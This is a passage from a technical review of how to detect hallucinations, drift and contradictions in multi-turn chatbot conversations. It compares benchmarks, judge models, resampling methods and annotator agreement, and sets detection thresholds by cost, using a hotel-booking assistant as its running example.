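Pooling also can't identify which turn of which conversation went wrong, though it can show an operator that the assistant has become worse since an update. Comparing sets of transcripts serves the same purpose. When Burdisso and colleagues compared sets of corrupted dialogues with sound ones, three measures ranked the sets with an average τ of 0.88 to 0.91.

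### When there is no usual sequence

Someone chatting about a career change, a novel and a sore knee follows no workflow, so almost any turn could come next and an improbable one is weak evidence of a mistake. A checker can then only compare the conversation with the user's goal, which may be hard to identify. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) reports that in 30% of conversations from a commercial set, and 49% of those from another collection, no single user message contained most of the distinctive vocabulary of the user's requests. A checker that took the first message as the goal would therefore often have only part of it. The goal may also change, and *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that models then often keep working partly towards the old one.

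In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured drift without a workflow by using a second model as a reference. At each turn, they compared the tested model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which had the original goal in its prompt. The gap levelled off after a few turns. Reminding the models of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the gap, and for Llama 3.1 8B its estimated long-run level fell from 20.4 to 17.6. In the more realistic of the two tests, the models played customers, not assistants. The method also needs access to token probabilities, and a large gap may reflect a different style as well as a lost goal.

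Other detectors look for a breakdown in the conversation. *ChatChecker* (2025) labels each turn by whether the conversation is easy to continue, difficult to continue smoothly or difficult to continue at all. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) prompts a judge to decide whether the latest reply is incoherent, irrelevant or disruptive. Both should catch an abrupt change, like most of those in DialFork, but are less suited to slow drift, in which every reply is easy to continue from.

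A company with many old conversations can train a detector on how they ended. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for customer support and for chats in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. The detector learns which turns tend to precede failure without labels for individual turns. Its best accuracy was 81% for support and 68% for persuasion. The warning often has to come late. In failed support conversations, three judge models rated only about 5% of turns as highly relevant to the failure, and the first of these came, on average, 73% of the way through. Casual chat is harder because it often has no clear success or failure to learn from.

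The subject of a conversation may help show where to look for drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations and found that they stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about therapy or philosophy. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), 160 of 449 sessions contained drift. In most types of session, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle. Only 12% of the episodes involved drift in the process, which suggests that a detector that looks for skipped steps would miss most drift in similar conversations.

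For open-ended chat, the most practical option is probably to give a judge model a written statement of the user's current goal, taken from the running record, and have it check after each reply whether the reply serves that goal. A single digression is normal, so the checker could wait for two or three unhelpful replies in a row and report the first as the likely starting point. This would delay the alarm by a few turns. The starting point would also be approximate, because a conversation that drifts slowly may have no single turn where it went wrong.

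## Hallucinations that agree with the conversation

When the Lisbon assistant says that breakfast runs from 7 to 10, it answers the user's question, follows the normal course of a booking and contradicts no earlier turn. But the hours are wrong, and checking the reply against the conversation cannot reveal the error. In the best available set of real chats, errors that conflict only with facts outnumber those that such a check could catch.

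### What people found in 400 real chats

Ren and colleagues counted hallucinations by type in a test set they call AuthenHallu. They started from a public collection of a million conversations between people and 25 chatbots, recorded from April to August 2023. They kept English chats of exactly two exchanges, removed harmful ones, and left out groups made up mainly of stories or code, which are hard to mark objectively. They sorted the rest by subject and chose 400 typical chats, which contain 800 replies.

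Three people labelled the first 200 chats, and one of them labelled the other 200. The three agreed only moderately on whether a reply contained a hallucination, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In the final data, 251 replies (31.4%) were labelled as hallucinated.

| Type | Replies | Share of hallucinated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-conflicting | 157 | 62.5% |
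| Input-conflicting | 85 | 33.9% |
| Context-conflicting | 9 | 3.6% |

By these labels, a perfect checker that used nothing but the conversation would catch the input-conflicting and context-conflicting replies, 94 of 251, or 37%.

Much of that 37% can be detected without any earlier turns. The annotators labelled the evasive reply about amphetamines as input-conflicting, and its fault is clear from the question alone. A context-conflicting case can also occur within a single reply, as when a chatbot works out the price of a bat with equations that don't follow from one another.

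The figure is a poor guide to longer conversations. The first reply in each chat has no earlier reply to contradict, and the second has only one. An assistant that has already made 20 statements has many more chances to contradict itself.

The chatbots were also weak. Nearly 46% of the chats were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, and only five of the 400 were with GPT-4. Current models know more and follow instructions better, so both main types of hallucination should be rarer, but it is hard to say which has declined faster.

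The labels may understate what a checker could do. Each hallucinated reply has a single label, so a reply with a false fact and a contradiction counts only once. A checker can also detect some factual errors without outside information. For example, it can often redo a sum from the numbers in the question, and replies about maths and number problems had a hallucination rate of 60%.

### Showing the judge the first exchange

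Ren and colleagues also used the chats to test six open models as judges. They first gave each judge a single question and its reply. In a second test, they also included the first exchange when the judge assessed the second reply. The first replies had no earlier exchange to include, so this change could affect only half of the verdicts.

| Judge | F1 without the first exchange | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
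| Qwen3 32B | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% |

Only Qwen3 32B improved, and by so little that it could be chance. Its precision rose from 63% to 68%, while its recall fell from 65% to 61%. Llama 3.1 8B caught more hallucinations but raised many more false alarms. Flagging all 800 replies would give an F1 of about 48%, so several of these judges offered little benefit over doing that.

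The likely explanation is that the labels included at most nine contradictions, so the first exchange could help a judge find only a few, and it gave a weak judge more text to misread. The result is little evidence of how strong judges perform in long conversations. GPT-5, for example, caught most of the contradictions in the dialogues from Sato and colleagues.

Combining judges didn't help either. The best majority vote had an F1 of 62.7%, slightly below Qwen3 32B alone, which suggests that the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

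### A false premise from the user

Suppose the Lisbon user writes, "Breakfast starts at 7, so can we eat before a tour at 7:45?" The assistant replies, "Yes, you'll have plenty of time." The reply agrees with the user's message, but the user has the wrong time, and the family will find the breakfast room closed. The checker in *TEA-Bench* accepts any detail that the user has stated, so it might count the false hour as supported.

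Models accept false premises fairly often. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote questions about health, science and general knowledge that made assumptions with varying degrees of confidence. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions. They were only 2% to 11% more accurate than models that don't reason first, and how confidently a question was worded still affected their answers.

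A judge model reads the same question as the chatbot and may accept the same false assumption. Researchers can avoid this in tests because they know which assumption is false. The judge prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes the question, the false assumption, the correct information and the reply, and the judge decides only whether the reply challenges the assumption. A deployed checker doesn't have the correct information unless it looks it up.

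The running record can list "Breakfast starts at 7" as unconfirmed, since the user is not an authority on the hotel. This at least avoids making the problem worse.

### An early mistake that later replies build on

The false premise can also come from the assistant. For example, it might invent a breakfast start time of 7:00 and later advise the user to eat at 7:30.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) followed errors of this kind through three-turn conversations. They prepared 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had a language model play the user and ask two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source didn't exist as cited or didn't support the claim.

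Hallucination rates rose over the conversation in law, research and medicine but fell in programming, apparently because the programming questions narrowed from building something to fixing one function. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models relying on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 repeated the largest share, 34 of 166.

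Repeated references can't be the whole explanation, since most of the wrong references appeared only once. The simulated user also had instructions to ask specific follow-up questions, which may be harder to answer. But repeated references are a particular problem for detection, because an invented paper's second appearance matches its first.

*MedBench v5* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models that interpret medical information. Withholding, delaying or contradicting information had little effect on how often the models introduced unsupported claims, but it made them more likely to keep such claims and use them in later diagnostic reasoning. An explicit contradiction sometimes made a model more cautious but didn't reliably stop the error from spreading.

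### Answering before the user has finished

Many early mistakes begin as guesses about something the user hasn't said yet. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing at most one piece per turn.

In one example, a user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Over the next few turns, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours. The right answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. If the model sticks to three, its last reply agrees with its earlier one but ignores what the user just said.

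The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. Listing the same pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording was not the main cause. The models' best runs got 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled.

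Premature answers seem to be part of the problem. In programming and maths, conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and harder problems may also prompt earlier answers. But Laban and colleagues also found traces of abandoned guesses in the finished work. Correct programs written over several turns were 27% longer than those written in one.

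The drop persists in newer models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested GPT-5.2 on four of the six tasks. It averaged about 91% when it got complete instructions and 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces. They point out that the simulated users don't object to the assistant's wrong assumptions, and that models often treat the next message as approval. The score rose to 72.6% when a second model rewrote the conversation as one clear request.

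A checker could likewise mistake a user's silence for confirmation. If the assistant assumes that two of the four Lisbon guests are children, and the user moves on to parking, that assumption should stay unconfirmed in the record.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier replies cause later failures. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, whose scores fell by 14 and 16 percentage points when instructions arrived in pieces. The researchers then replaced every earlier assistant reply in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged." and had the model write its last reply again.

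On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes. It also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, so the earlier replies had been helping in some conversations. Removing them helped most when the model had to call software functions, but made results worse on average in programming.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in a selection of failed conversations. In 76 of the 157 conversations that had a right or wrong answer, at least one replacement led to a success. Some of these successes were probably luck, since each conversation had about six chances and repeated runs didn't always give the same result. The distance between the replaced reply and the end of the conversation made almost no difference, so a checker that looks only at recent turns could miss the reply that caused the failure.

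Developers can train away some of this behaviour. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait or ask when information was missing, and then to match the answers they would have given to a single complete message. This closed 75% to 100% of the gap on maths problems.

Checking replies against the user's messages can catch many of the remaining errors. In these experiments, the user eventually supplies everything the task requires, so an answer of three hours conflicts with the remark about melting. The checker misses this error only if it gives the assistant's earlier answer as much weight as the user's message. An invented breakfast hour is harder to catch because the user never states the right one.

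### A plausible detail that nobody mentioned

The reply "7 to 10" needs no earlier mistake or false premise. The assistant simply fills a gap with something that sounds right.

*HalluHard* shows how convincing such details can be. In one example, a model cites a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and gives the correct authors and year. But it describes the questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A checker that only confirmed the paper exists would pass the claim.

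Such errors were much more common than invented sources. The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred in claims about research papers.

| Model | Source wrong or missing | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

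The questions were deliberately hard, and both models are about a year old, so the rates will be lower in ordinary use.

In a separate test with short questions, models were more likely to decline to answer when the artwork or paper was invented than when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data usually contains traces of the obscure item, which give the model enough to guess from. A small hotel's breakfast hours are also real but obscure. The model may well have been trained on text about the hotel, but not recently or thoroughly enough to give the correct hours.

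### When the right reply looks like a contradiction

Suppose the assistant answers the question about the early tour correctly: "Breakfast doesn't start until 8, so you'd have to skip it." This reply contradicts the user's message, so a checker that assumes everything the user says is true would wrongly flag it. The checker would also wrongly pass the reply that promises plenty of time.

The same thing happens when the assistant corrects itself without saying so. It might first guess that breakfast starts at 7, then look up the hours in the booking system and tell the user 8. Here the earlier reply is wrong, so the checker should report the contradiction without assuming that the error is in the newer reply.

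It is not clear how often existing detectors flag justified corrections. There is better evidence on a related problem: efforts to make chatbots challenge false premises can also make them reject true ones. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested several methods and model families on four sets of questions. Methods that made the models better at rejecting false premises consistently made them worse at answering questions with true ones. The main cause was a fact-checking step that often rejected assumptions only because it couldn't verify them.

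Few questions in ordinary use contain a false premise, so gaining accuracy on those questions while losing it on the rest is a bad trade. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 questions contain a false premise. A method that raises accuracy on those 50 from 50% to 80% gains 15 correct answers, but if it lowers accuracy on the other 950 from 90% to 87%, it loses about 28. In the study, overall accuracy did fall on a realistic mix of questions.

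A detector that treats unsupported claims as false would make the same mistake. When the user and the assistant disagree about the hotel, the detector should conclude that the conversation isn't enough to determine who is right.

### Looking up the answer

The most direct check is to look up the hotel's current timetable in the booking system or on its website. A checker can then accept "8 to 10" and reject "7 to 10".

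The judge in *HalluHard* shows what a careful search involves:

1. A language model extracts a claim and its source from the reply.
2. It writes a search query and gets up to five results. If they don't settle the question, it tries again, up to five times.
3. Software opens the most promising web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most.
4. A model decides separately whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, another model with its own search tool takes over.

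Reading the full source seems to help. This judge agreed with two human annotators on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for an older method that uses only the short extracts on a search results page. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The test covered only about 120 claims from ten replies, so the difference between the methods is roughly seven claims.

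Search can also mislead a checker that ignores the conversation. A program often defines its own functions, and a web search for one of these would find nothing, making it look invented. So for programming questions, Fan and colleagues gave the judge the whole reply instead of separate claims.

Giving the assistant a search tool prevents some but not all hallucinations. In *HalluHard*, web search cut the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that retrieval improved answers, but every retrieval method tested still did worse on average when the request arrived over several turns. One reason is that splitting up a request changes what the search finds. A checker should therefore search with a complete claim, such as the name of the hotel and its breakfast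 hours, rather than the user's latest message.

### Asking the model again

A checker without a trustworthy source can test whether a model's answers to the same question agree. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, does this by comparing a reply with several others generated from the same prompt. The assumption is that facts the model has learned will stay the same across replies, while made-up details will vary.

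Semantic entropy turns the disagreement into a number. An entailment model first groups answers that have the same meaning, so "8 to 10" and "from eight until ten" count as one. The score is then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers are "7 to 10", H is 0. If five are "8 to 10", three are "7 to 10" and two are "7:30 to 10:30", H is about 1.03. A high score means that the model is probably guessing.

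In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) tried a version that asks only once more. They put nearly 2,000 factual questions to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from 2022, then asked again with an opening phrase such as "It must be" already in place. The second answer matched the first for 83% to 90% of correct answers and 33% to 48% of wrong ones, depending on the phrase and the set of questions. Flagging every change would therefore have caught between half and two-thirds of the errors, but would also have flagged 10% to 17% of the correct answers.

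Newer models may behave differently. The researchers also left out questions whose answers change over time, where a model with old information is most likely to repeat the same error. If the model learned that the Lisbon hotel opens breakfast at 7, and the time has since changed, it may still give 7 in all ten new answers. A shared misconception has the same effect, as does a question that prompts one particular fabrication. For example, GPT-4o gave Halperin much the same invented link between Baroque music and quantum physics every time.

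The conversation can make the repetition worse. Once the assistant has said that breakfast starts at 7, it may copy that statement into any later answer in the same conversation. The checker should therefore ask the question again in a new conversation that includes the hotel's name and anything else the question depends on, but not the assistant's earlier answer.

A checker could also keep the user's messages and replace the assistant's with "Acknowledged," as Li and colleagues did. They didn't test this as a detector, but their counts give a rough idea of how it might perform. A checker that flagged every reply whose answer changed would have caught at least 51% of the failures and flagged at least 15% of the successes.

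### Signals inside the model

Resampling takes extra computation, which a developer with access to the model's internals can sometimes avoid. The simplest signal is the probability the model assigned to each token as it wrote the answer. On one set of questions, Joo and colleagues found an average log probability of −0.13 for correct answers and −0.28 for wrong ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 88% and 76%. That difference is too small to make the signal reliable alone.

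Probes trained on a model's activations, like those of Salehmohamed and colleagues, can do better. But a probe has access only to what is in the model, so if the model confidently learned the wrong hour, its activations may look much like those for a correct answer.

### Telling the two breakfast times apart

Whether resampling separates "7 to 10" from "8 to 10" depends on what the model happens to know:

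| Evidence | "7 to 10" (false) | "8 to 10" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Hotel's current timetable | Contradicted | Confirmed |
| Resampling, if the model knows the hours | Suspicious | Looks sound |
| Resampling, if the model is guessing | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Resampling, if the model learned the old hours | Looks sound | Suspicious |

When the model is guessing, resampling correctly detects the uncertainty, but it flags the correct reply as well as the incorrect one. When the model has learned the old hours, resampling misclassifies both replies. Internal signals will probably fail in much the same cases, because they depend on the same knowledge.

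Checking the timetable is the only way to tell the two replies apart that doesn't depend on what the model knows, provided that the timetable is up to date and belongs to the right hotel. The checker still needs the conversation to find it. The user asked about "breakfast", and the hotel's name appears only in turn 2. If the hotel has different breakfast hours at weekends, the answer also depends on the new arrival date in turn 3.

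## Testing a detector and deciding what to do with a flag

A developer can check the breakfast hours against the timetable, but looking up every claim in every reply would be slow and expensive. The developer has to decide which flags are worth checking, and that depends mainly on how often the detector is right. Measuring this requires conversations in which someone has already marked the faults.

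### Where test conversations come from

Researchers obtain hallucinated replies for testing in three ways:

| Source | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes hallucinations on request ("induced") | Cheap, and the place of each error is known | The errors may carry traces of the request |
| Models hold simulated chats and someone labels them | The errors arise without prompting | The questions are simpler and more alike than real ones |
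| People label real chats | Both questions and errors are natural | Labelling is slow, and rare faults stay rare |

Induced errors remain popular because they are easy to produce. For example, *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) trained a detector on 18,453 generated examples and used four judge models to check the examples' quality.

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on HaluEval, a dataset whose wrong answers ChatGPT wrote on request. They then removed the reference text from the test examples. On summaries, F1 fell from 96% to 73%, as expected when a detector loses its evidence. On dialogue it fell only from 82% to 79%, so the classifier must have been judging most replies without using that text. When they applied the same classifier to scientific claims, it labelled nearly all of them as hallucinated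 and was right 35% of the time.

### HalluDial and DiaHalu

Two test sets from 2024 extended testing from single answers to dialogues. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) started with 4,094 dialogues in which each assistant turn came with a short reference text. Five models each wrote a new reply for each of the 18,357 assistant turns, and GPT-4 labelled 21,706 of these 91,785 replies as hallucinated. GPT-4 was also asked to write two hallucinated replies for each turn, one that contradicted the reference text and one that added something the text didn't support. With the original, non-hallucinated replies, the set has 146,856 examples.

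Neither kind of induced error has to conflict with an earlier turn. A high score on HalluDial is therefore good evidence that a detector can compare a reply with a reference text, but only weak evidence that it would catch the wrong arrival date in Lisbon.

Luo and colleagues trained their own judge, HalluJudge, on part of the data. Macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound replies. The last column is estimated from the published accuracy and average recall.

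| Judge | Macro F1, induced | Macro F1, natural | Natural errors caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluJudge | 98% | 59% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 75% | 69% | 37% |

HalluJudge had the best overall score of any model tested, but it missed about four in five naturally occurring errors. It had probably learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes mistakes when asked to.

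The last row is odd because the same version of GPT-4 had labelled the natural replies. When labelling, it had a sound reply to compare them with. Without that reply, it caught only about 37% of the errors it had marked. Either the sound reply helped a great deal or the labels are unstable.

For *DiaHalu*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 talk to each other. Where the copy playing the user sounded unnatural, the researchers rewrote its messages and had the models continue from there. Annotators labelled 1,103 dialogues, averaging about seven rounds each, and found hallucinations in 476. The dialogues cover factual questions, tasks such as booking, casual chat and mathematical reasoning. One of the five fault labels, "incoherence", covers both conflicts with the user's input and self-contradictions, so a score for that label can't show which of the two a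 detector catches better.

GPT-4 did best in the original tests, with an F1 of 53% when it reasoned step by step, but flagging every dialogue would have scored 60%. GPT-3.5 caught only 3% of the hallucinated dialogues, most of which it had probably generated itself.

A recent result on DiaHalu shows how misleading F1 can be. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 210 task dialogues. Gemini's F1 was 53%, ten points above GPT-4's earlier score without step-by-step reasoning. But with 97% recall and 37% precision, it must have flagged about 198 of the 210, so it was little better than flagging them all. The paper's own method has the model build a small database from the dialogue and query it before deciding. This raised F1 only to 58%, but it cut false alarms from about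 125 to 30. It also lowered recall to 57% and needed five prompts instead of one.

### When annotators disagree

A detector's score can be no more reliable than the labels behind it. Kappa, the measure of agreement in several of the earlier studies, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when faults are rare. Suppose two people each mark 30 of 1,000 replies as conflicts, but only 15 replies are marked by both. They agree on 97% of the replies. Chance alone would produce about 94% agreement, so kappa is only 0.48.

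Annotators of the real chats in AuthenHallu agreed with a kappa of only 0.591. Ren and colleagues also scored each annotator as a detector against the others' labels, and the average F1 was 74%. That is a fairer target than a perfect score for their best judge, which reached 64%.

Higher agreement often reflects an easier task. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98, but the annotators could compare against verified answers. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), where annotators saw each planted error beside the original text, kappa ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. Borderline cases lower agreement. For the summaries in *FaithBench* (2024), a similar measure was 0.75 for the clearest categories and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

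A perfect detector can look mediocre when the labels it is tested against contain errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 replies contain a real conflict, and the annotators miss 3 of them and wrongly mark 10 sound replies. A detector that flags exactly the right 30 matches 27 of the 37 replies the annotators marked. Its measured precision is 90% and its recall 73%, though it has made no mistakes. Lewis and colleagues' students overturned about a quarter of one dataset's verdicts, which suggests that errors on this scale are quite possible.

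Some researchers leave out disputed cases when they compare an automatic detector with human labels, as in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026). The remaining cases are probably easier, so it is better to keep the disputed ones under their own label and report results with and without them.

Models used in place of human annotators can also disagree. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled treatment recommendations from identical prompts and agreed little, with an average kappa of 0.118.

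### Why most flags can be wrong

As the pairwise checks for contradictions showed, precision drops when faults are rare. If π is the share of replies with a conflict, then

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate]

The table applies this to 1,000 replies and a detector with 80% recall.

| Replies with a conflict | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
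|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 30 | 10% | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| 30 | 1% | 24 | 10 | 71% |

The first two rows describe the same detector. It looks excellent on a balanced test set, but in ordinary use four out of five of its flags are wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would help far more than raising recall to 100%, which would add only six correct flags.

In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured this effect outside language models. Their detector used sudden price moves in share-index futures to identify economic announcements. On two sets of dates where announcements were common, its precision averaged 95.5%. On a third set, where only about a tenth of the dates had an announcement, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted.

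Recall and the false alarm rate carry over to new data better than precision does, but they can still change. The futures detector's recall was 90% on one set of dates and about 66% on another. The variation can be much larger for replies, as it was for Sinha's embedding-based detector.

The rate of faults also varies widely between test sets, so a developer can't use a base rate from someone else's. In *HalluScan*, small models hallucinated on 2.5% of multiple-choice commonsense questions and 93% of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

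A test set with too many faults can even lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models spot false entries in reference lists, using a set in which 54% of the entries were false. The last column shows the results at the same recall and false alarm rates if only 2% were false.

| Judge | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 on the test set | Precision at 2% (calculated) |
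|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 77% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 73% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 63% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest F1 of the four models but the highest precision at a realistic rate. At that rate, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false. Checking references is a different task from checking replies against a conversation, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

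### A test for the Lisbon assistant

A developer could test a detector for the hotel assistant as follows:

1. Label a random sample of real replies, using at least two people. Reviewing only the flagged replies would never reveal a miss. At a base rate of 3%, 1,000 replies contain about 30 conflicts. That is enough to estimate the false alarm rate well, but a recall of 24 out of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%.
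2. Plant more conflicts, and score each kind separately. The kinds should include outdated requests, contradictions of the assistant's own statements, replies that miss the question, and conflicts that only three or more turns reveal. An average can hide a complete failure, as it did with the classifier from Rathore and colleagues, which almost never recognised incoherence. The detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* missed 1% of overt errors but 47% of those involving the size of a number. Scores on planted and natural errors should also stay separate, for the reason HalluJudge illustrates.
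3. Match each faulty reply with a sound one that differs only in the fault, such as "your arrival on 14 May" for "your arrival on 12 May". It is also worth keeping the reply and changing the history. Without the user's correction in turn 3, "12 May" is right. A detector that ignores the history will give both versions the same verdict, and one of the verdicts will be wrong.
4. Include sound replies that look faulty. Examples are an open correction about the steps, a reply that uses the new date, and an answer about Porto after the user has changed the subject. Kim and colleagues found that most models were too ready to flag genuine papers published after their training data ended, so a recently opened hotel would be another good case.
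5. Test long chats as well as short ones. The developer can insert 20, 50 or 100 unrelated turns between a statement and the reply that contradicts it, and see when recall drops or false alarms rise. AuthenHallu's two exchanges and DiaHalu's seven rounds are too short for this.
6. Set the threshold on separate conversations. All versions of a conversation must stay on the same side of the split, or the detector will meet familiar text in the final test. Reusing dialogues in this way probably explains the extra false alarms from Burdisso and colleagues' live detectors.
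7. Run the detector with and without the history. If the scores for outdated dates barely change, the detector is relying on something other than the conversation.

The last step needs some care because some faults should not depend on the conversation history. For example, a reply that makes only general remarks about hotels doesn't answer a question about breakfast, regardless of what was said earlier.

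### Setting the threshold by cost

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. This invented example compares a sensitive setting (80% recall, 10% false alarms) with a strict one (50% recall, 1% false alarms) on 1,000 replies, 30 of which conflict with the conversation. The unit of harm is one false alarm, and the example assumes that every correct flag leads to a repair.

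| Cost of a miss | No detector | Strict: 15 misses, 10 false alarms | Sensitive: 6 misses, 97 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 109 |
| 5 | 150 | 85 | 127 |
| 20 | 600 | 310 | 217 |

The sensitive setting becomes the better choice when a miss is about ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only twice as bad, the sensitive setting is worse than having no detector.

The Lisbon assistant needs more than one threshold. An irrelevant remark wastes a few seconds, but a false statement about step-free access could leave a wheelchair user unable to enter the hotel. The detector should therefore flag possible errors about access on much weaker evidence than it requires for irrelevant remarks.

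### Choosing a response

The assistant can write the reply again, ask the user, look the fact up, pass the conversation to a person, or send the reply unchanged and log the flag. Whether acting is better than logging depends on a simple comparison. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, e the share of real faults that the response repairs, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of interfering with a sound reply, and D the cost of the delay. Acting is worthwhile if

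p × e × M > (1 − p) × F + D

Suppose acting on a flag repairs 90% of real faults and the delay does a fifth as much harm as a false alarm. If 20% of flags are right, acting is worthwhile only when a miss does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 71% are right, acting is worthwhile even when a miss does slightly less harm than a false alarm.

Regenerating a reply is quick and suits errors that the conversation itself can settle. For "arrival on 12 May", the prompt for the new reply should include the user's correction, because the model might otherwise repeat the error. However, the system may keep regenerating until it produces a faulty reply that the detector misses, as happened when Nie and colleagues used their detector to choose replies. Regeneration could also remove a true warning about steps, so it is a poor response when the earlier statement may be the false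 one.

Asking the user works for facts on which the user is the authority, such as their arrival date, but not for facts such as when the hotel serves breakfast. "Are you arriving on the 12th or the 14th?" is a reasonable question if the messages are ambiguous, but it would irritate a user who has just given the date.

Facts about the hotel need to be looked up, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove a claim false. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to publication databases, its recall rose from 84% to 97%, but so did its false alarm rate, from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found no match. Running a rule-based program first and sending only the uncertain entries to Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked better, with 99% recall and 4% false alarms. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these results as an upper limit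 on performance.

A person can weigh evidence that the detector lacks, but review takes time. At two minutes per flag, reviewing the flags from 1,000 replies would take about four hours with the sensitive detector (121 flags) and just over an hour with the detector that has a 1% false alarm rate (34 flags). Human review makes the most sense for the few flags where a mistake could do serious harm and a lookup has failed.

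Logging a flag adds no delay and can't make a good reply worse. It doesn't help the current user, but it lets the developer spot a recurring fault or evaluate a new detector before it can affect replies.

For the Lisbon replies, this leads to the following choices:

| Flagged reply | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| (1) General remarks | Regenerate | Log |
| (2) "arrival on 12 May" | Regenerate with the date from turn 3 | Ask the user |
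| (3) "the entrance has steps" | Look up the entrance and hold any booking | Send to a person |
| (4) "7 to 10" or (5) "8 to 10" | Look up the hours | Tell the user that the hours are unconfirmed |

### Whether acting on flags reduces errors

There is much less evidence about the effects of acting on flags than about detection. Chundru and Biswas report that a small model's hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7% after further training, but they trained it on pairs of sound and hallucinated answers from HaluEval, not on replies that the detector had flagged. They also measured the improvement with the detector, which had been trained on the same dataset, an overlap they acknowledge. The model may have become more truthful, or it may just have learned to avoid the style of HaluEval's wrong answers.

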